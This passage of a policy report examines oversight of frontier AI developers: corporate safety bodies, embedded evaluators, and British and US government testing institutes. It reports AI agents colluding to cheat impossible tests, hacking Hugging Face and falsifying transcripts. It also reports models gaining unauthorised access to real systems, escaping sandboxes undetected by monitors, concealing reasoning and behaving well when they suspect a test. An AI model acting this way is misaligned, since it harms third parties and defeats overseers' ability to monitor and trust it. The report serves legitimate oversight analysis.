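Anthropic's equivalent body chooses directors and does not rule on models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put safety ahead of profit, but under ordinary company law only shareholders could elect, remove or sue them. In 2023 the company therefore created a special class of shares and gave them all to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The shares let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The trustees began with one seat out of five and were to gain a majority in stages, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate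 Governance, 2023), which was written by lawyers who had worked on the design. They gained that majority when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to Anthropic, their appointees now hold most of the seven seats.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", the company said in January 2026. The newest, appointed in July, is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Quartz reported that trustees are paid only for their time and service and hold no equity. In this respect they are more independent than most company directors, who often receive shares.

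The trustees have a right to advance notice of some actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. They also learn about new models through Anthropic's safety framework, the company's written plan for measuring and responding to dangerous capabilities. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the plan decided whether a model could go ahead. They had to send their decision and the supporting evidence to the board and the Trust before acting on it, but the trustees had no vote on the release.

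There is no public record of the Trust stopping or changing a release, and Anthropic did not design it to make such decisions. Anthropic said it expected the trustees to stay out of day-to-day matters and to ensure, for example, that the company's leaders have reason to evaluate models carefully and not simply to be first to market. If the leaders failed to do so, the trustees could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. That threat may influence managers, but carrying it out would probably take far longer than a release decision. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Any advice the trustees gave about this is not public.

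Shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic defends this as a safeguard for an untested design, and the required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that the founders would receive shares with extra votes before the company's stock market listing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2 percent of Anthropic. If the extra votes counted towards the supermajority, the founders could more easily weaken the Trust, which oversees them, or protect it from new shareholders who wanted to remove it.

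### Who decides under the companies' safety frameworks

Other developers describe in their safety frameworks how they will decide whether to stop. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 judgements.

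Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The median for risk governance, which covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit and board oversight, was 20 percent. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, which earned it 75 percent on that criterion.

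Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies leave themselves wide discretion. Frameworks use wording such as "may consider" pausing development or acting "as appropriate", and they do not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. In practice, the chief executive and other senior managers decide unless another document gives that power to someone else. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so a company could use a competitor's lower standards as an excuse for lowering its own.

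These scores measure what companies have written down, which can differ considerably from what they do. OpenAI's main framework, for example, dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. According to the audit, in September 2026 it still did not mention the committee's power to halt a release, so someone who read only the framework would underestimate the committee. The framework also overstates how well OpenAI had prepared. The company had promised to update it before any model reached the highest level of capability, but it classified Astra at that level before making the update.

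In the assessment, a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance but 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas nobody has yet worked out how to measure some AI risks. If so, most developers could quickly name a person with a veto and give auditors a role without any new science.

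### Testing the design choices

The five choices identified by Schuett and colleagues help to separate what went wrong in each case.

| Body | Responsibilities | Legal structure | Who chooses members | Are decisions binding? | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Opinions on difficult uses of AI | None of its own | Google | No | Four planned meetings |
| Axon's board | Opinions on police products | None of its own | Axon, at the outset | No | Staff support from a university policing institute |
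| OpenAI's committee | Safety in development and release | Committee of the nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | Yes, at least on releases | Part-time directors, with a right to company staff and services |
| Anthropic's Trust | Choosing directors and giving advice | Trust holding special shares | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Yes on directors, no on releases | Pay for time and service |

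Google's panel failed because of its membership, before the rest of its design could matter. A company that wants a politically diverse panel should expect some staff to object, and it needs to decide beforehand whether it will defend the people it invites. Axon chose members who were willing to disagree with it and supported them, but it kept the final decision and control over which questions they saw. Binding votes would have blocked the police trial, but they would have blocked the plan for schools only if Axon had also been required to submit every new use to the board.

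OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust have much stronger legal structures, but their weaknesses are harder to see. The committee can halt a release but may lack the staff to know when it should. The Trust controls most of the board, but its influence on any particular model is indirect. Neither publishes its decisions about models, so outsiders have little to judge them by. Outsiders did know what Axon's advisers thought of the company's product, although the advisers had no power over it.

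The main argument for internal bodies is that they can see more, and earlier, than anyone else. A director can ask to see a model during training, along with test results, commercial plans and warnings from staff. Directors must also keep the company's secrets, so the company has one less reason to refuse. An outside regulator may need months to obtain the same material. An internal committee can also act within hours. Companies have begun to let outside evaluators work among their staff, but unlike a board, those evaluators cannot order a halt.

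Access to information has depended on what managers choose to pass on. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from Twitter. The 2025 terms partly address this by entitling Kolter to everything the company's directors receive. But they do not help if the directors receive nothing, and during the Hugging Face attack even OpenAI's engineers took weeks to understand what their agents were doing. Getting information quickly also helps less when part-time members have to judge several versions of a model within a few months.

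The main objection is that the people who pay for an internal body can dissolve it. Google dissolved its AI ethics council after nine days. Axon kept its board but bypassed it. OpenAI's investors had no right to remove its directors in 2023, but the directors still lost their fight to remove the chief executive because staff and money could move elsewhere. Anthropic's shareholders can rewrite its Long-Term Benefit Trust if enough of them agree. Good legal drafting has some value because it makes such moves slower and more visible, and a company that publicly abolishes its safety committee has to explain why.

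OpenAI's committee has one protection that the others lack. OpenAI cannot lawfully abolish the committee's power to halt releases without California's consent, because its agreement with the state ends only if both sides consent in writing. The state can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. OpenAI accepted these terms because it began as a charity and needed the attorneys general not to object to its restructuring. Most AI companies began as ordinary businesses, so no attorney general has the same power over them. Even at OpenAI, the protection depends on state officials noticing a breach. The company's senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, but the agreement does not require OpenAI to tell them when the committee asks for a delay or when managers refuse one.

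## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. Sam Altman then made the same commitment for OpenAI, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Outside evaluators with such access are called embedded evaluators.

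Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that this is too late because the company's staff have already been using the model by then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Models can also often tell when someone is testing them, so they may behave better in a test than in ordinary work.

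Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the attack on Hugging Face supports the conclusion, because OpenAI's agents were still in training and testing at the time. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

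### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

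The companies had wanted more control than that. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

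Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard better than most. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it said it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept extensive free access to the companies' models, which it needs for its tests.

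Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, whose position is different because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's specialist AI business will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish.

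Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The point about revocation is the hardest to answer. Anthropic made its commitment alone, and no law would prevent it from ending the arrangement, although doing so soon after a public promise would be embarrassing.

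### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced narrower agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies how AI models work internally. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each of the four organizations works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

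Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as scoped. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions it worked under and the limits of its work.

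Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these contracts. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs.

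Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. If OpenAI does not release its strongest models, the public will learn nothing about them from this assessment.

However, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disagreements to it directly. This could matter more than the public report, because the committee can act on the findings and seems to have few technical staff of its own.

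Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's September promise. The pilots may still lead to something closer to what Altman promised, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027.

The pilots also improve on OpenAI's earlier terms. Under those terms, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors had to submit every publication for approval, and anything they discovered using an unreleased model was confidential. OpenAI has since given up some control over the wording of reports, but in Transluce's case it has kept the restriction on internal models.

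### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR had already worked inside OpenAI during the summer. The main part of the attack on Hugging Face ran from 8 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

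Nine days later, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, arrived at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

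The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received test tasks that were impossible because of an error, and they worked together on ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The agents had falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

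These findings are much more detailed than what outsiders could have worked out from public information. But OpenAI chose the inquiry's dates and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI resumed its large training run two days after METR published, and the inquiry could not show whether the new safeguards were good enough.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, adds that the investigators' analysis used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR acknowledged having too much material for people to read, so it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had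 more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and said it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

METR's investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after a serious incident, and they said this affected their judgement calls during drafting and negotiation. They stood by their conclusions. Public money could have paid for the computing, but only a legal right of entry would have removed this pressure, because METR would otherwise still have needed an invitation to the next investigation.

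### Other results

Embedded work has also exposed weaknesses before they led to an attack. A METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood did the same at OpenAI, and METR published their results in October. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models are trained using rewards. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI reported that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The change is substantial, but it is unclear how much the testers contributed to it, since OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face attack.

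Embedded evaluators can also compare what a company tells the public with what it believes privately. In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version of the same report, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate but gave readers less cause for concern than the confidential one.

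METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere is one of the things Amodei says he fears. The redactions also mean that readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

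These terms improve on those of METR's first exercise of this kind, which produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four companies shared their most capable internal models with METR, and each approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, and Anthropic has compared METR's team to resident bank examiners. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal regulator, work permanently at the largest national banks. They have the same kind of daily access as METR's staff but a very different legal position.

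| | American bank examiners | Evaluators inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | A contract or a promise |
| Funding | Fees that the regulator charges the banks it supervises | Donations for METR, payment by Anthropic for Accenture, often with free computing from the company |
| Questions | The bank must answer and open its records | The company can refuse |
| Written findings | The bank must correct the problem by a deadline | The company can ignore them |
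| Orders | The regulator can fine the bank, remove managers or restrict its business | None |
| Final power | The regulator can close the bank | None |
| Publication | Examination reports are confidential, but most formal orders are public | Public reports, after redactions |

A bank cannot avoid the fees by switching examiners, as a company can switch auditors. The regulator can also escalate gradually, so a bank that ignores a question or a deadline has reason to expect an order. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, forbade Wells Fargo to grow until it improved its management, because employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent. The restriction lasted until 2025. A similar order for an AI company might forbid it to train a larger model until it fixed its monitoring, but nobody embedded at Anthropic or OpenAI can issue one. AI evaluators have an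 advantage in that METR can warn the public directly, while bank examiners are not allowed to publish what they find. This matters more for an overseer that has no other way to apply pressure.

Credit Suisse shows that giving a supervisor strong powers is not enough either. Swiss banks pay for their supervisor, FINMA, through fees and levies. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA carried out more than 100 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and demanded hundreds of corrections. It could not fine the bank, but it could restrict its business, ban managers from the industry or withdraw its licence. The bank still had repeated scandals, and in March 2023 customers withdrew their money so fast that it nearly collapsed. FINMA had a plan ready to take control of the bank and restructure it, but the Swiss authorities feared that this would set off a wider financial crisis. They instead arranged for UBS, the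 bank's largest rival, to buy it with state support.

An AI regulator whose only serious power was to shut down a major developer might hesitate in the same way, particularly if hospitals, banks and government departments relied on that developer's models. It would probably find smaller powers easier to use, such as delaying one training run or suspending one internal use. But Credit Suisse received many lesser demands over the years and still didn't change enough, so a regulator has to be willing to escalate when a company does not comply.

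Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision began as an agreement among banks and legislation made it binding only later. The current evaluations could develop the same way. They give evaluators practice, and they would give legislators evidence about what access an inspector needs.

### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it released on 29 September 2026, companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Under the accord, internal teams will deal with the risks that emerge, and an independent committee of each company's board will oversee the findings and the response. Anthropic says it signed the accord, and OpenAI says its four pilots are a way to meet its commitments under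 it.

The accord does not specify who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article in Fortune, calls this a critical gap, because two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the assessors' work. As chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems, Desai would gain from such rules.

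The companies and evaluators acknowledge much of the problem. Anthropic said in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. This will make its report easier to compare with others, but it does not certify that Transluce is competent. California's legislature has passed a bill that would have the state certify private verifiers by 2028.

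Accreditation would not settle what assessors have to examine. A 2021 New York City law requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Under the accord, a company could similarly limit even a well-qualified assessor by insisting on a narrow scope, as OpenAI did when it excluded its planned remedies from METR's inquiry.

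## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each employ government scientists to test frontier models before companies release them. Taxpayers fund these teams, so they avoid the conflict of interest that Accenture faces at Anthropic. But neither team can stop a release or require a company to hand over a model.

### The institutes and their agreements

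Britain founded its institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The institute grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) to emphasise crime and national security. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so no Act of Parliament sets out its powers. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

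The Biden administration set up the American institute in the same year, also as an AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The institute's work changed less, and it still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

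CAISI may now have a third name. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers to an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is probably the same body. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

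The American institute briefly had some legal backing. Under an executive order from President Biden, companies were to submit the results of their own safety tests before releasing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and CAISI has since relied on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and later updated them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

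These agreements let CAISI evaluate models before deployment and research their capabilities and security risks. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reports that the three newer partners provide versions with reduced or disabled safeguards. Microsoft has a similar agreement with AISI, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

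CAISI does this work with far less money than AISI. Its budget is usually given as $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers this too little to assess models systematically. Sexton took the figure from an article by another think tank, the Institute for Progress, not from government accounts. It is plausible, since Congress provided $10 million for the US institute in 2024. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, which the conservative America First Policy Institute and an early draft of a bipartisan AI bill also proposed.

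CAISI's own count of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret, although it seems high for that budget. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 frontier systems studied over two years. CAISI counted evaluations rather than systems, so several of them could concern the same model. The total also doesn't distinguish a few days spent on one question from months spent on a full assessment.

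CAISI's leadership is also insecure. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days and was replaced by Chris Fall. A director who can lose the post that quickly has little protection if a test result embarrasses the administration.

### A test of Claude Mythos 5.2

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, AISI tested an early version with its safeguards switched off, partly to learn how easily a monitor could catch the model misbehaving. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reviews an agent's actions or written reasoning and can stop it before it causes harm. AISI published the results on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and an accompanying technical paper. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives many of the figures but not the length of the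 test.

The researchers put the model in a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and asked it to escape. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64 percent of its runs. When it tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time. That rate was below 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for a recent model that AISI called Derwent, without naming its developer.

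The 45 percent figure excludes runs in which the model refused. If Mythos 5.2 refused as often in this sandbox as it did overall, about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. This lower figure describes how the model responded to this request, but the 45 percent is a better guide to the danger from a version that no longer refused. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so these results do not mean that monitoring has stopped working.

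AISI tested other models for related weaknesses. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are most useful when the model has to write its reasoning down to solve a hard problem. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong secondary-school competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This was tested only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models conceal their reasoning in ordinary use.

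In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". They had predicted the trend in May.

Neither the summary nor the news report mentions any change to the release of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic may have used the results privately, but customers did not have them when the model came out, because AISI published them 23 days later. A test that informs only the developer can still improve a model, but outsiders cannot tell whether the developer ignored a warning.

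Testers may also have too little time. In July, some told Axios that companies were giving them far less time with models before release than they used to (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Rising computing costs made the problem worse.

### How much a clean result is worth

A single success in a test proves that a model can do something dangerous, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. The testers may have run out of time or given poor instructions, or the model may have held back. The last possibility matters most in an alignment evaluation, because a misaligned model would have a reason to behave well during the test.

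In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote much less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

A simplified calculation shows how this could weaken the evidence from a test. Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 20 percent chance of having a hidden fault. The tester's scenario never raises a false alarm, and it would expose the fault nine times out of ten if the model acted as it does in ordinary use. The table gives the chance that the fault exists after one clean run, depending on how often a faulty model behaves well because it suspects a test.

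| Runs in which suspicion makes the model behave well | Chance that a run exposes the fault | Chance of a fault after one clean run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2% |
| 43% | 51% | 11% |
| 96% | 4% | 19% |

In the worst case, the clean run provides almost no evidence, since it lowers the tester's estimate only from 20 percent to 19. A hundred clean runs would be much stronger evidence, but only if the model's behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is a fair sample of its behaviour overall. It might not be, because a model may fail to suspect a test mainly when the task is dull and gives it no reason to misbehave.

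The 96 percent figure does not establish that the worst case is true, because a model can treat a situation as a possible test without behaving differently. The 43 percent in the table comes from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, as reported in cheema's (2026) forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators examined the model's internal workings and judged that in 43 percent of transcripts it treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models ranged from 32 to 36 percent. But suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how far, or in which direction, suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Until someone measures that, an alignment test that finds no problems in a model like this deserves little weight on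 its own, and an overseer would do better to rely on dangerous capabilities that testers have demonstrated and on records of real use.

Bad test results are more reliable evidence than good ones, as AISI learned from an accident in its own testing. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents and had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that the victims rely on.

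In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation to test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought everyone involved was imaginary. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

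The accident also shows that testing can itself be dangerous, and that a public institute can make the same kind of mistake as a company. AISI reported the accident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

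### Which government tests first

During that pause AISI also did not get access to one of the most important new models, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September only to a group of American organisations. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some people in Britain feared Washington would become the only government to review frontier models.

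Two weeks later Politico reported a likely explanation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. According to Stan, a senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

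The evidence that the US administration reversed its request is weaker. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that it had, and that companies could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, covered this but had no immediate comment from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic. AISI later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, which supports the Telegraph's account but does not show whether American testers still went first.

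The dispute's effect on British testing is hard to judge. AISI had already paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, so it probably could not have run those on Mythos 5.1 in September even with access. It could have run others, including tests of how easily a model evades monitors.

The episode showed that AISI's money, experienced staff and working relationship with Anthropic were no substitute for access to a model that Anthropic would not send. The decision was not entirely Anthropic's, because a company that needs Washington's permission to sell abroad has good reason to agree to a White House request. The White House had left Britain's status unclear for some time. In August it had not said whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" entitled to early access under its new arrangements, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

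CAISI is safer from this threat because it belongs to the government that made the request. But companies can withdraw from their agreements with it, and the administration can bypass it. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified benchmark for deciding which models the government should examine early. The order gave CAISI no equivalent role, although lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine expected its experts to contribute.

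### The case for legal powers

Sexton argues that a voluntary system lets a company withdraw at any time, which Americans would not tolerate for medicines or nuclear technology. The obvious remedy is a law requiring companies to submit their models. The institutes already have test environments, specialists and several years of experience with frontier models, while a new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool of people. CAISI is part of the department that controls exports of advanced AI chips, and it could consult classified intelligence more easily than a private auditor. Sexton suggests CAISI as one possible judge of whether a model may be released.

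Sexton also concedes two drawbacks. Government agencies can take years to decide, while new models appear every few months. Giving the executive branch formal control over releases would also make it easier for a president to punish a company for political reasons. A legal duty to submit models would need deadlines to address the delays and some protection for CAISI's director to address the risk of political abuse.

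Another objection is that companies would cooperate less with a body that could punish them. They currently give CAISI access to versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which are the versions most likely to produce alarming results. If those results could block a product, company lawyers would have a reason to contest every request for access. In American aviation, pilots have long been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, because they would be less willing to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration.

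The testers might also become less frank. AISI can publish the 45 percent escape rate with all its qualifications because the number has no legal effect. If it could stop a release, Anthropic would have good grounds to challenge the choice of the weakest sandbox and the exclusion of refusals. AISI's staff might then report only what they could defend in court, and leave out early suspicions that would have helped the developer fix a problem.

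These objections are strongest for information that only willing employees can supply, such as an account of a near miss that nobody else noticed. They are weaker for access to the model itself, because a law can specify which version a company must provide, by what date and with which safeguards removed, and inspectors can check whether the company has complied.

A testing institute can have the power to examine a model without the power to ban it. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch has a legal right to evidence from a crash, but its job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and a separate body regulates the airlines. AISI could similarly have a right to test models and publish its findings, while a regulator decided what to do about them. This would protect some of the institute's candour, though companies would still know that the regulator could read its reports.

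British law could not guarantee access to every model. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but a company might delay its British launch, and the American government could forbid it to send the model to Britain. It would be even harder for Britain to get access to a model that Anthropic or OpenAI used only inside its American offices. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would find a British rule harder to avoid. The American government has legal authority over more of the leading developers, so an equivalent power for CAISI would cover much more of the industry.

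In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. By late 2026 the government had other priorities. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, promised at the United Nations in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI said in October that it would help develop these standards but was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

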